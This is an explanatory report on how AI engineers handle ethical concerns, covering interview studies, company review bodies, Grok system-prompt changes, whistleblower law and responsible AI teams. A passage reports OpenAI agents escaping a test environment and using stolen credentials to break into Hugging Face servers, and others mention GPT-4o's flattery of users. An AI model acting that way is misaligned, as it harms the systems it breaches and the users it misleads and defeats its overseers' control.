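Even a skilled engineer may do nothing about a harm that seems to be someone else's responsibility. Modern software encourages this attitude because engineers assemble it from modules that other people wrote. For example, one person might train a face detector, another might build it into a security camera, and a shop might then use the camera to look for thieves.

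David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and academia for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they were unable to answer them. Many thought the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. Widder and Nafus argue that guidelines contribute to the problem by assuming that one engineer can see and control a whole system, and that it would be better to ask what each person can do from their position in the chain.

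An engineer who trains a face detector and a shop that uses it are responsible for different parts of the harm it causes. Engineers who leave ethics to the user have a point, because they can't foresee every shop that will use the detector, and a shop's manager knows far more about how guards treat the people it flags. But if the detector often misses Black faces because the training data left them out, the shop can't retrain it and may never find out why it fails, so nobody deals with the training data unless the engineer does.

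For *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia. They assigned much of the ethical responsibility to the organisations that set the terms of their work, to the people who use the product, and to AI systems that change in ways their makers do not control. The practitioners accepted some themselves, but saw it as limited because they could decide so little. Baldwin and colleagues describe a later review of 38 papers, which also found that many practitioners were unsure who was responsible for ethical failures, and that developers tended to pass responsibility to users or senior managers.

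More recent interviews show that some developers still reason this way. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, most of them recruited through professional connections or referrals. The group, interviewed between October 2025 and February 2026, included police and charity staff as well as developers. One developer said that questioning the ethics of a technology was "always on the applicator", meaning whoever uses it. An investigator who worked with data from the dark web said that, after several rounds of checking, the decision was "up to the courts". By then, the software has already influenced whom the police investigate and what evidence the court sees.

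All 14 participants worked against trafficking, but they noticed different dangers. One, an investigator, helped to find victims by linking visa, travel and financial records. Asked whether this could lead to profiling by nationality or race, the investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Another worked on a chatbot for people who might be victims, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses and includes a button for leaving quickly. Its designers try not to leave the kind of digital trace that the investigator's work depends on. Both participants want to help victims, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute the difference largely to their professions and institutions, which lead people to recognise some problems as ethical and overlook others.

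Some engineers conclude that a project raises no ethical issues. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" is short for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation between April and November 2023. They also interviewed two members of the responsible AI team and three data scientists. The organisation had invited the researchers to help improve its procedures, which already included templates, training modules and personal coaching.

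The data scientists mostly ignored this. One filled in the parts of a template that helped her trace her data and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its forms after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that the responsible AI team attended, the subject came up once, in passing. One data scientist, asked about possible concerns, immediately told the researchers there were none.

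Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly why some engineers overlook ethical risks. Most well-known stories about unfair AI involve race or gender, so engineers whose data include neither may assume they have nothing to worry about and miss a risk to privacy or to disabled people. This is a guess based on a single organisation, where the researchers observed only meetings and could not record them. But they reached people who would seldom volunteer for an interview about responsible AI.

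Other engineers rely on company policy. *Exploring How AI Engineers Perceive and Develop Translational Ethical Competency*, by Ali, Zhu and Kim, reports early results from 12 interviews with engineers who design AI systems in a range of industries. Several said they used their organisation's policies and internal procedures to think through ethical concerns. This can work well when a policy covers the decision. But few policies are likely to specify where to set a classification threshold or how many rows of data a group must have to be kept in the dataset, so an engineer who relies on policy to identify ethical issues will make many of these choices by default. The interviewers also gave participants a set of ethical principles and a case about self-driving cars to discuss, which is more prompting than most engineers get in their ordinary work.

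Doctors can look to shared professional duties for guidance, as well as to their employer. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, cited by Fantus and colleagues, argues that AI development has no comparable common aim, duty to the people it serves or long-established norms. *Excuses, Excuses*, which draws on earlier studies of developers, argues that they feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a strong professional community that could examine their choices.

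### Do engineers want what the public wants?

An engineer who accepts responsibility still has to decide which values come first. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch et al., 2022) compared the opinions of 175 AI practitioners with those of a representative sample of 743 people in the US and 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Practitioners considered responsible AI values less important overall than the public did.

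According to Deng and colleagues, the public also gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than practitioners did. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public and the crowdworkers tended to put safety and privacy first. Women and Black respondents rated the values more important than other respondents did, so the make-up of an engineering team may affect which concerns it takes seriously.

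This gap matters even if every engineer means well. For example, a team could ask job applicants for their ethnicity and religion to check a hiring model for discrimination. An engineer who cares most about fairness would want the data, but an applicant who cares most about privacy might prefer not to give it, and could reasonably fear a leak. Both positions are decent, but the engineer decides, and the applicant may never learn that there was a choice.

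Ethics training might make such an engineer more thoughtful without bringing their priorities closer to the applicant's. The way to learn what applicants want is to ask them. The public's ranking isn't automatically right either. Fairness often protects minorities, and a majority may value it less because it needs the protection less.

The survey is also several years old, and practitioners' priorities vary from one survey to another. In two surveys from 2024 and 2025, practitioners gave fairness and transparency lower priority than reliability, safety and accountability. Deng and colleagues think differences in context and sampling probably explain the conflicting results. A company should therefore be wary of assuming that its engineers share the priorities of the public or of engineers elsewhere.

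### Is the problem a lack of knowledge or a lack of power?

Alessia Vlasceanu and Caroline Jay, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, think engineers already know enough. Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody can explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but could not.

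The engineers Vlasceanu interviewed blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed, and said that raising concerns could damage their careers. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Vlasceanu concludes that "training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference", and that companies need to change the conditions in which engineers work. The university's announcement leaves out how many engineers she interviewed and how she chose them, so it is hard to judge how widely the finding applies. The researchers plan a larger survey.

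Other research also suggests that engineers often lack the power to act on ethical concerns. More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. In a survey of software developers that Baldwin and colleagues cite, 25% of participants from marginalised groups did not feel able to intervene when an ethical issue arose. One person Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed was building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea and wanted to spend time with its intended users. The fellowship that funded the work provided no money, contacts or authority for this, and the participant lost motivation and never finished the prototype. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* similarly argues that scientists whose AI research has military uses may fully understand the danger but have no say in who uses their work.

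The evidence that engineers know enough is weaker, because interviews miss problems that people never noticed. The engineer who deleted the column for sex would probably have told Vlasceanu that unfair decisions were a serious risk, and might have offered the deletion as an example of dealing with it. Naming unfairness as a danger is also much easier than finding it in one's own data. A larger survey would have the same weakness if it only asked engineers which risks they recognise. A better test would be to give engineers a realistic project with known flaws, with enough time and authority to fix them, and count the flaws they missed.

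Vlasceanu and Jay could also be right about many decisions but not all. The reviewed papers suggest this. If more than 120 of the 161 report missing expertise and more than 120 report a lack of support from the company, at least 80 must report both. An engineer who chooses a fairness metric alone usually has the authority to choose a better one and lacks only the knowledge. But an ethics course would do little for an engineer who already knows that a model fails for older patients and whose manager has promised it to a hospital by Friday.

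The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed had received training and coaching from their organisation, and nobody stopped them from filling in the section on fairness, so they do not quite fit either description. They did not believe that the section applied to them, and client deadlines gave them a reason not to look closely. More training of the same kind would probably not have helped. More authority probably would not have helped either, because they had no concerns to act on.

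Knowledge and power can also affect each other. A measurement of sycophancy, for example, would have given OpenAI's testers a stronger case against the GPT-4o update, though it might not have stopped the release. And engineers who never get time to test a model on different groups have little reason to learn how.

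## Where does an engineer's concern go, and who decides?

An engineer who thinks a model is unfair or unsafe can rarely decide alone what to do about it, because someone else has to agree to delay the launch, pay for better data or change what the model predicts. The engineer will usually raise the concern first with a colleague or a manager. Some companies also have advocates who promote responsible AI in their own division alongside another job, and a central office that reviews risky projects. The engineer can also take the concern to the people who approve launches, to senior executives or the board, or outside the company to a regulator or a reporter.

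| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague or manager | Anyone on the team | The manager, or the client on contract work | Only if the manager has that authority |
| Local advocate | Staff in the same division | Usually the product team | Rarely; the advocate gives advice and refers cases upwards |
| Review office | Staff whose project meets its criteria | The office, or executives in difficult cases | Yes, if company rules require its approval |
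| Launch gate | Staff who run the required tests | Whoever signs off the launch | Yes, for the risks it covers |
| Senior leadership or board | Mostly people with access to them; some companies have an anonymous line | The chief executive, then the directors | Yes |
| Regulator | Anyone, though the law protects only some from retaliation | Officials | Sometimes; many can only investigate and seek fines |
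| Press | Anyone, at their own risk | Editors choose what to publish, and the company chooses how to respond | Only through public pressure |

A manager can fix a small problem in an afternoon but can seldom cancel a product. The board can, but its members are unlikely to hear about a detail like a classification threshold.

### What happens when engineers object

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of software engineers about ethical concerns they had had with systems they worked on. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered the survey, and 21 of them also gave interviews. Some built AI, but many worked on other software. Survey respondents had 17 years of coding experience on average, and 102 lived in North America or Europe. The results show what engineers tried and what got in their way. We can't use them to estimate how common such concerns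 are or how often managers resolve them, since people volunteered because they had something to report.

Concerns were easier to resolve when they threatened less of the business. One engineer found a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes. There had been several well-known crane accidents, so his company welcomed the warning, investigated and traced the problem to a data entry error.

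The same engineer fared much worse when he objected to the client's plan for the software to round down GPS coordinates before deciding whether a property was eligible for insurance. The rounding would have wrongly excluded some homes. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, and suggested that the software answer "maybe" for properties close to the boundary so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he quit.

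Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and objected to the business itself. He thought there was no point in telling the founders, since he would have been asking them to close the company.

Some engineers had more success when they left ethics out of the argument. A machine learning researcher worried that software for identifying people from their faces could lead to surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build software that checks whether two pictures show the same person instead, by arguing that his team was too small for the harder task. But the managers had agreed only about staffing, so they would have had no reason to keep to the safer project if they had hired more people.

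Even when a manager agreed with an engineer's ethical concern, nothing might change. One developer's boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The developer proposed turning the tracking off whenever someone left the site. His boss accepted that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings but refused to approve the extra work.

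Engineers who refused outright had mixed results. One thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered the update. A consultant quit a project that aimed to identify customers likely to take on debts they could not afford, and believed it would fail without him because nobody else there had the skills. But a respondent who had turned down a contract learned that the company had hired someone else, and thought he might have done more good by accepting the job and doing it badly. Another respondent deliberately did poor work on a system for getting past spam filters. This approach may spare people some spam, but the manager never learns that anyone objected.

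Refusing is also easier for some people than for others. Several respondents said that having savings or no dependents had made it easier to act. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on H-1B work visas who quit or are fired have to find a new employer quickly or leave the US. Some people also found it harder to confront a boss they liked.

Widder and colleagues conclude that efforts to improve ethics in technology should help engineers gain the power to resolve problems, including by acting together, and not only help them spot problems. The cases support this for engineers who already have a concern. But every participant had already noticed something wrong, so lack of power was bound to appear a greater obstacle than lack of knowledge.

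Newer evidence suggests the difficulties have continued. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey in which more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Their regret doesn't show that they raised a concern or that anyone ignored it. But the engineers in the University of Manchester's 2026 study also said that speaking up could damage their careers.

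### Who feels free to criticise

Some concerns are never addressed because nobody mentions them in a meeting. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives people a "license to critique", the sense that they may raise ethical criticism with their team. They recruited 12 people from three teams at two multinational companies and, for comparison, four members of an activist group. One team worked on AI that observes and assists factory workers, another gave ethical advice on its company's products, and the third built and evaluated algorithms for a media streaming service.

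Each group spent 90 minutes playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game that combines a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately, asking how the game differed from discussions of ethics at work. Comparing the two gave players a fairly safe way to talk about conversations that their employers would not have let a researcher record.

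Employees often described concerns as in or out of "scope". An out-of-scope concern might be real, but it was one the team supposedly couldn't do anything about. At the streaming company, someone had brought up the effect of large language models on the climate, and colleagues replied that the company had told them to use the models. The company's ethics forms had narrow questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information. Engineers sometimes dismissed a possible harm as an edge case that would never happen. This can be reasonable when time is limited, but people from small groups are edge cases in many datasets, so dismissing edge cases may leave out the people whom a model already serves worst.

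What people said also depended on who was in the room. The only woman on the factory team felt free to discuss risky subjects during the game because her boss was absent. She had heard that she was "too negative at work", and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she cared about most. She had no engineering background, and when an engineer seemed wrong she doubted her judgement, thinking "he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". At the streaming company, one participant would not have brought up the surveillance software on employees' laptops in front of managers.

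The team that advised on ethics played with its manager present, and its members said they could speak freely. So a manager's presence doesn't necessarily silence a team, though in a group of three, anyone who complained about the manager would have been easy to identify. Many other teams were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive. All the teams that took part had discussed AI ethics before, and criticism may be harder in teams that haven't.

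One man on the factory team said these questions weren't his job because the company had a specialist committee and a team member who dealt with them. Several of his colleagues considered this division of labour a serious problem. It works only if concerns reach the specialists and the specialists have the authority to act on them.

### Review bodies at the large companies

Microsoft staff must report a project for central review if it is a "sensitive use". The company's *Responsible AI Standard* applies the term to systems that could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The Office of Responsible AI reviews these projects and can impose requirements beyond the usual rules. After reviewing software that imitates a person's voice from recordings, for example, Microsoft continued to sell it but restricted who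 could use it and for what purposes.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) counted more than 900 cases since 2019, including about 300 in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. The 2023 total amounts to fewer than one case a day at a company with more than 200,000 employees. These figures don't show how many projects the office changed or stopped.

Google DeepMind has had two councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council assesses research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, while its AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from very capable future systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people.) Under the February 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches certain dangerous levels of ability can go on general release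 only after a corporate governance body, such as one of these councils, finds the case for its safety adequate. The councils can therefore hold up a release, but senior DeepMind staff lead them, so they are not independent of the company.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so an engineer who convinces the group does not by itself stop a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release.

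The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided a channel for staff to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, which also called for a way to take reports about that officer's conduct to the board. The channel covered only breaches of this policy, which dealt with catastrophic risk, so someone concerned that Anthropic's model flattered users would have needed another route.

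### Severe risks and everyday choices

These structures cover very different amounts of an engineer's work. Microsoft's criteria include many ordinary products, such as the software for ranking job applicants described earlier. But the office reviews a project as a whole, and unless the team mentioned it or a reviewer asked, it probably wouldn't find out that engineers had deleted a small ethnic group from the data.

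OpenAI's framework has a much higher threshold. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Flattery falls far below that threshold, so the framework would have been little use to the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt off.

Even for severe risks, it is often unclear who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or who could veto it.

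One criterion was having a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score on it was zero. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit, in which staff independent of a project check whether it followed the rules. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score. Low scores are also unsurprising when a young industry has to meet the standards of much older ones. But an engineer deciding where to take a concern has to rely on what the company has written down, and would often not learn from these documents who could say no.

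No central office could examine every default setting, and work would stop if engineers had to ask about each one. Most everyday value decisions therefore get no more than a code review, in which another engineer checks a change before it takes effect. The review usually catches programming mistakes, but the reviewer may have no more reason than the engineer who wrote the change to ask whom it will affect.

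### Changes to Grok's instructions

A value decision can also skip code review. According to xAI, this happened twice at the company in 2025, both times involving the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question, so adding one sentence to it can change the answers everyone gets.

In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation because they thought it would help. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

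On 14 May, Grok began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement on X, xAI blamed an unauthorised change, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The person who made the change had bypassed the existing code review for prompts. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have a team monitor the answers 24 hours a day.

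Both changes were intentional choices about what users should read on a political question, and the public noticed both before the company acted. In February, the employee apparently thought the change was an improvement, which a second person might have questioned. However, nobody outside xAI can check these accounts, and any company would find it convenient to blame one employee.

Review stops a harmful change only if a reviewer objects to it. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler. xAI blamed a code update that was live for about 16 hours and included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. It did not describe the update as unauthorised.

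### Reporting to a regulator or the press

An engineer who can't resolve a concern inside the company can take it outside, but may lose money or a job by doing so. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the demand. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about confidentiality agreements. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

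California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report a developer's violations of SB 53. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, keep the person who used it informed and pass reports to their directors.

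SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who sets reward signals might not qualify. A general California law also protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, and it could cover someone who thinks a hiring model illegally discriminates. Someone who believes a chatbot's flattery is harming users may have no protection under either law, because the harm is neither catastrophic nor clearly illegal.

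In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously. The EU's rules against retaliation have applied to reports about breaches of the Act since August 2026. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market, so a report could in principle stop a release. But the person reporting needs to suspect a breach of the law, as in most of the US.

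The US had no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers when Sayidali and colleagues published their article in August 2026. A Senate bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Two senators proposed nearly the same protection in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended it to contractors. The defence bill was still unfinished in October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the House with a Senate committee's version.

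Under anti-retaliation laws, an employee also has to prove why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that her coworkers will draw their own conclusions.

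Going to the press can get a quick political response. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported in September that US lawmakers were calling for new rules after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned that AI could escape human control. The following month, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the New York City Council's speaker invited Coxon, who had resigned in September, to testify as the council considered a package of AI bills. An engineer with doubts about the target variable in a lending model would have more trouble interesting a reporter, because that concern makes a weaker headline than a warning about human survival.

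### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The risks of talking to outsiders became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

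ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In their letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

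Neither account settles what happened. A company can have good reasons to limit what employees share, even with an evaluator it has invited, since details of a break-in could help someone repeat it. But without knowing what the researchers disclosed, nobody outside the company can judge whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule to remove critics. SB 53 might not have helped the researchers, because METR is not one of the authorities that employees can report to under the law's protection.

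The researchers then tried formal channels as well as public ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relied on a TechCrunch report, they addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. This is the researchers' impression, but it is plausible, because even employees who don't know which side was right could conclude that contact with an outside evaluator could get them fired.

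### The White House deadlines

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI with the White House. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to a timetable, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

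The timetable could give engineers a new place to take concerns about severe risks, especially at companies without an internal audit. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not a choice of training data or a threshold.

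None of the five commitments lets the internal team or the auditor stop a release, or gives ordinary engineers a right to contact either of them. Each company will also have to decide what its employees may tell the auditor. Korbak says he lost his job over a similar question.

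## How much can fairness and trust-and-safety teams change?

Large technology companies had teams for preventing harm long before the White House asked for them. A responsible AI team works on fairness, transparency or harm prevention in a company's AI products. It measures how a model's results differ between groups of people, advises engineers, builds testing tools and looks for ways people could misuse a product. A trust and safety team writes and enforces a platform's rules against harmful content and abuse, such as fraud, hate speech and posts that encourage self-harm. The jobs overlap, and some companies put their fairness specialists in trust and safety.

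*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites a professional association's estimate of more than 100,000 trust-and-safety workers worldwide, and Meta's figure of 40,000 for its own safety and security staff. Responsible AI teams are much smaller, and some consist of one person.

### Who works on responsible AI

Most of what outsiders know about responsible AI teams comes from interviews with people who do the work. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) combines interviews with ethnographic fieldwork on "ethics owners", its term for employees responsible for ethics across a company. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) covers what helped and hindered such employees. *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) draws on interviews with a wider group, including engineers and designers who had to consider responsible AI while building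 products. The personal risks of the job are a main subject of *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines whether the work changed products.

| Study | Fieldwork | People interviewed | Their backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Up to 2019 | 17 | Mostly computer science; a few in business or social science; one in the humanities |
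| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26, at 19 organisations | 10 in social science, 8 in computer science, 7 in law and policy, 1 in economics |
| Varanasi and Goyal | April to June 2022 | 23, at 10 organisations | 12 technical, 4 in business, 2 in law, 1 in journalism, 1 in ethics |
| Ali and colleagues | About 2022 | 25 | 24 with graduate degrees, in subjects from software engineering to the humanities |
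| Ahlawat and colleagues | February to July 2023 | 26, at 8 companies | Job titles only: 10 product or project managers, 9 engineers, 4 researchers, 3 others |

Of the 66 people in the three studies that count participants' backgrounds, one came from ethics and one from the humanities. Ali and colleagues also spoke to someone with a background in philosophy. The samples are small, and the researchers found many participants through contacts, so the true share of ethicists could be somewhat higher. Still, a company's responsible AI team probably doesn't include an ethicist.

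None of the five studies measured effects on products. They report what insiders said about their own influence, usually without including accounts from the product managers those insiders disagreed with. All the interviews are more than three years old, but the insiders' main complaint, that companies give this work a low priority, also appears throughout the review by Deng and colleagues, which covers studies up to August 2025.

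### Why product teams can ignore them

In late 2019, responsible AI was often volunteer work. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did it outside their official duties, and 14 worked on their projects alone. Their companies usually acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators. In several cases, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. The volunteers had trouble getting credit for this in performance reviews, which mostly rewarded work that brought in revenue.

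Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed a few years later held official posts, but they still depended on favours from product managers, who controlled the time and money needed to relabel a dataset or test a model on different groups. These managers seldom objected to fairness in principle, but they had launch dates to meet. Many consulted the ethics staff only after the model was trained, when there was time for small corrections but not for a change of direction. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff had built. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried.

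Pushing harder could be risky. Dave, as the researchers call him, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to notice a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he had to blow the whistle. He thought companies put this pressure on people too junior to make the decision. A Black woman who had worked at several companies said that people from marginalised groups were often the most committed to the work. She felt obliged to speak up when she saw something terrible happening, and had to stay diplomatic with colleagues whose replies reminded her of racist and misogynist internet forums.

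Ali and colleagues conclude that companies leave individuals to carry risks the organisation should carry. They contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements. The refusals could bias the results in either direction, because the most frightened people may have stayed silent and the most disappointed may have been glad to talk. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

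Even a well-known team may struggle to learn whom a product affects. Drawing on interviews and ethnographic observation in Silicon Valley, Moss and Metcalf (2020) point out in *Ethics Owners* that ethics owners must consider a product's effect on society but have information only about its users. A company that sells doorbell cameras, for example, hears from its customers but not from the neighbours the cameras film. Moss and Metcalf also found that the work rarely produced results that the usual business metrics could capture, and that some product staff saw ethics owners as an annoyance.

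### Which product changes people could name

Ahlawat and colleagues found that their participants could talk at length about measuring problems but often did not know what product teams had done with the results. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts anyone's work, but fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature.

The most specific change was a compromise over a generative AI product. Before the launch, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team thought the ability to handle these requests would help sell the product. After some argument, the product team kept that ability but accepted tighter restrictions elsewhere.

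Several teams had added fairness or toxicity scores to their companies' A/B testing software, so that engineers saw them next to the business figures. A participant whose team had done this said that "having people take action" on the scores was another matter. The ethics team at a social media company had no demographic data, so it designed a metric for reducing differences between individual users' experiences, hoping that differences between groups would shrink too.

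Ethics staff had more power during crises such as elections or public unrest, when product teams let them make changes the teams would otherwise have resisted. During one such period, an engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, which led to a longer project. But companies also chose quick fixes. One introduced a company-wide list of blocked terms before publicly demonstrating its main products, and the list broke other systems.

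Participants also described failures. An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before release was told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had detailed AI ethics guidelines and a formal release process. People working on generative AI at different companies said they had known about some of the faults that later made the news, but nobody had prioritized fixing them.

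A company could measure how much such a team achieves by counting, as Ahlawat and colleagues suggest, how often it releases an update despite the update pushing a bias metric past a set limit. If the count falls after the team gains more authority, the authority has probably made a difference. If the count stays the same, the company is collecting fairness scores without using them.

Several participants in the study didn't want more power, because they saw themselves as suppliers of information. They thought product managers should make the final decision, since product managers also had to consider cost and usefulness. This is reasonable, because a responsible-AI engineer without ethics training won't necessarily make a better value decision than a product manager without it. But the product manager has a launch date to meet, and so has a reason to play down any harm that would delay the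 launch.

### Turning an ethical concern into a business one

Ethics staff can seldom give orders, so they look for arguments their colleagues already accept. Legal arguments work best. One of Ahlawat's participants said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. A woman Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, and instead offers to help make a better product. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees appealed to concern for their company's reputation, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

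These arguments are often sincere. Many of Ahlawat's participants believed that a model that works for everyone is a better model, and that customers notice. But caring about customers can lead to different priorities than caring about fairness.

In an invented example, a million people each make one request a day to a voice assistant, and 10,000 of them speak a minority dialect. The assistant misunderstands 30% of the dialect speakers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. Its engineers have time for only one of two improvements. Cutting the majority's error rate from 5% to 4% would prevent 9,900 errors a day (1% of 990,000), while cutting the dialect speakers' rate from 30% to 5% would prevent 2,500 (25% of 10,000).

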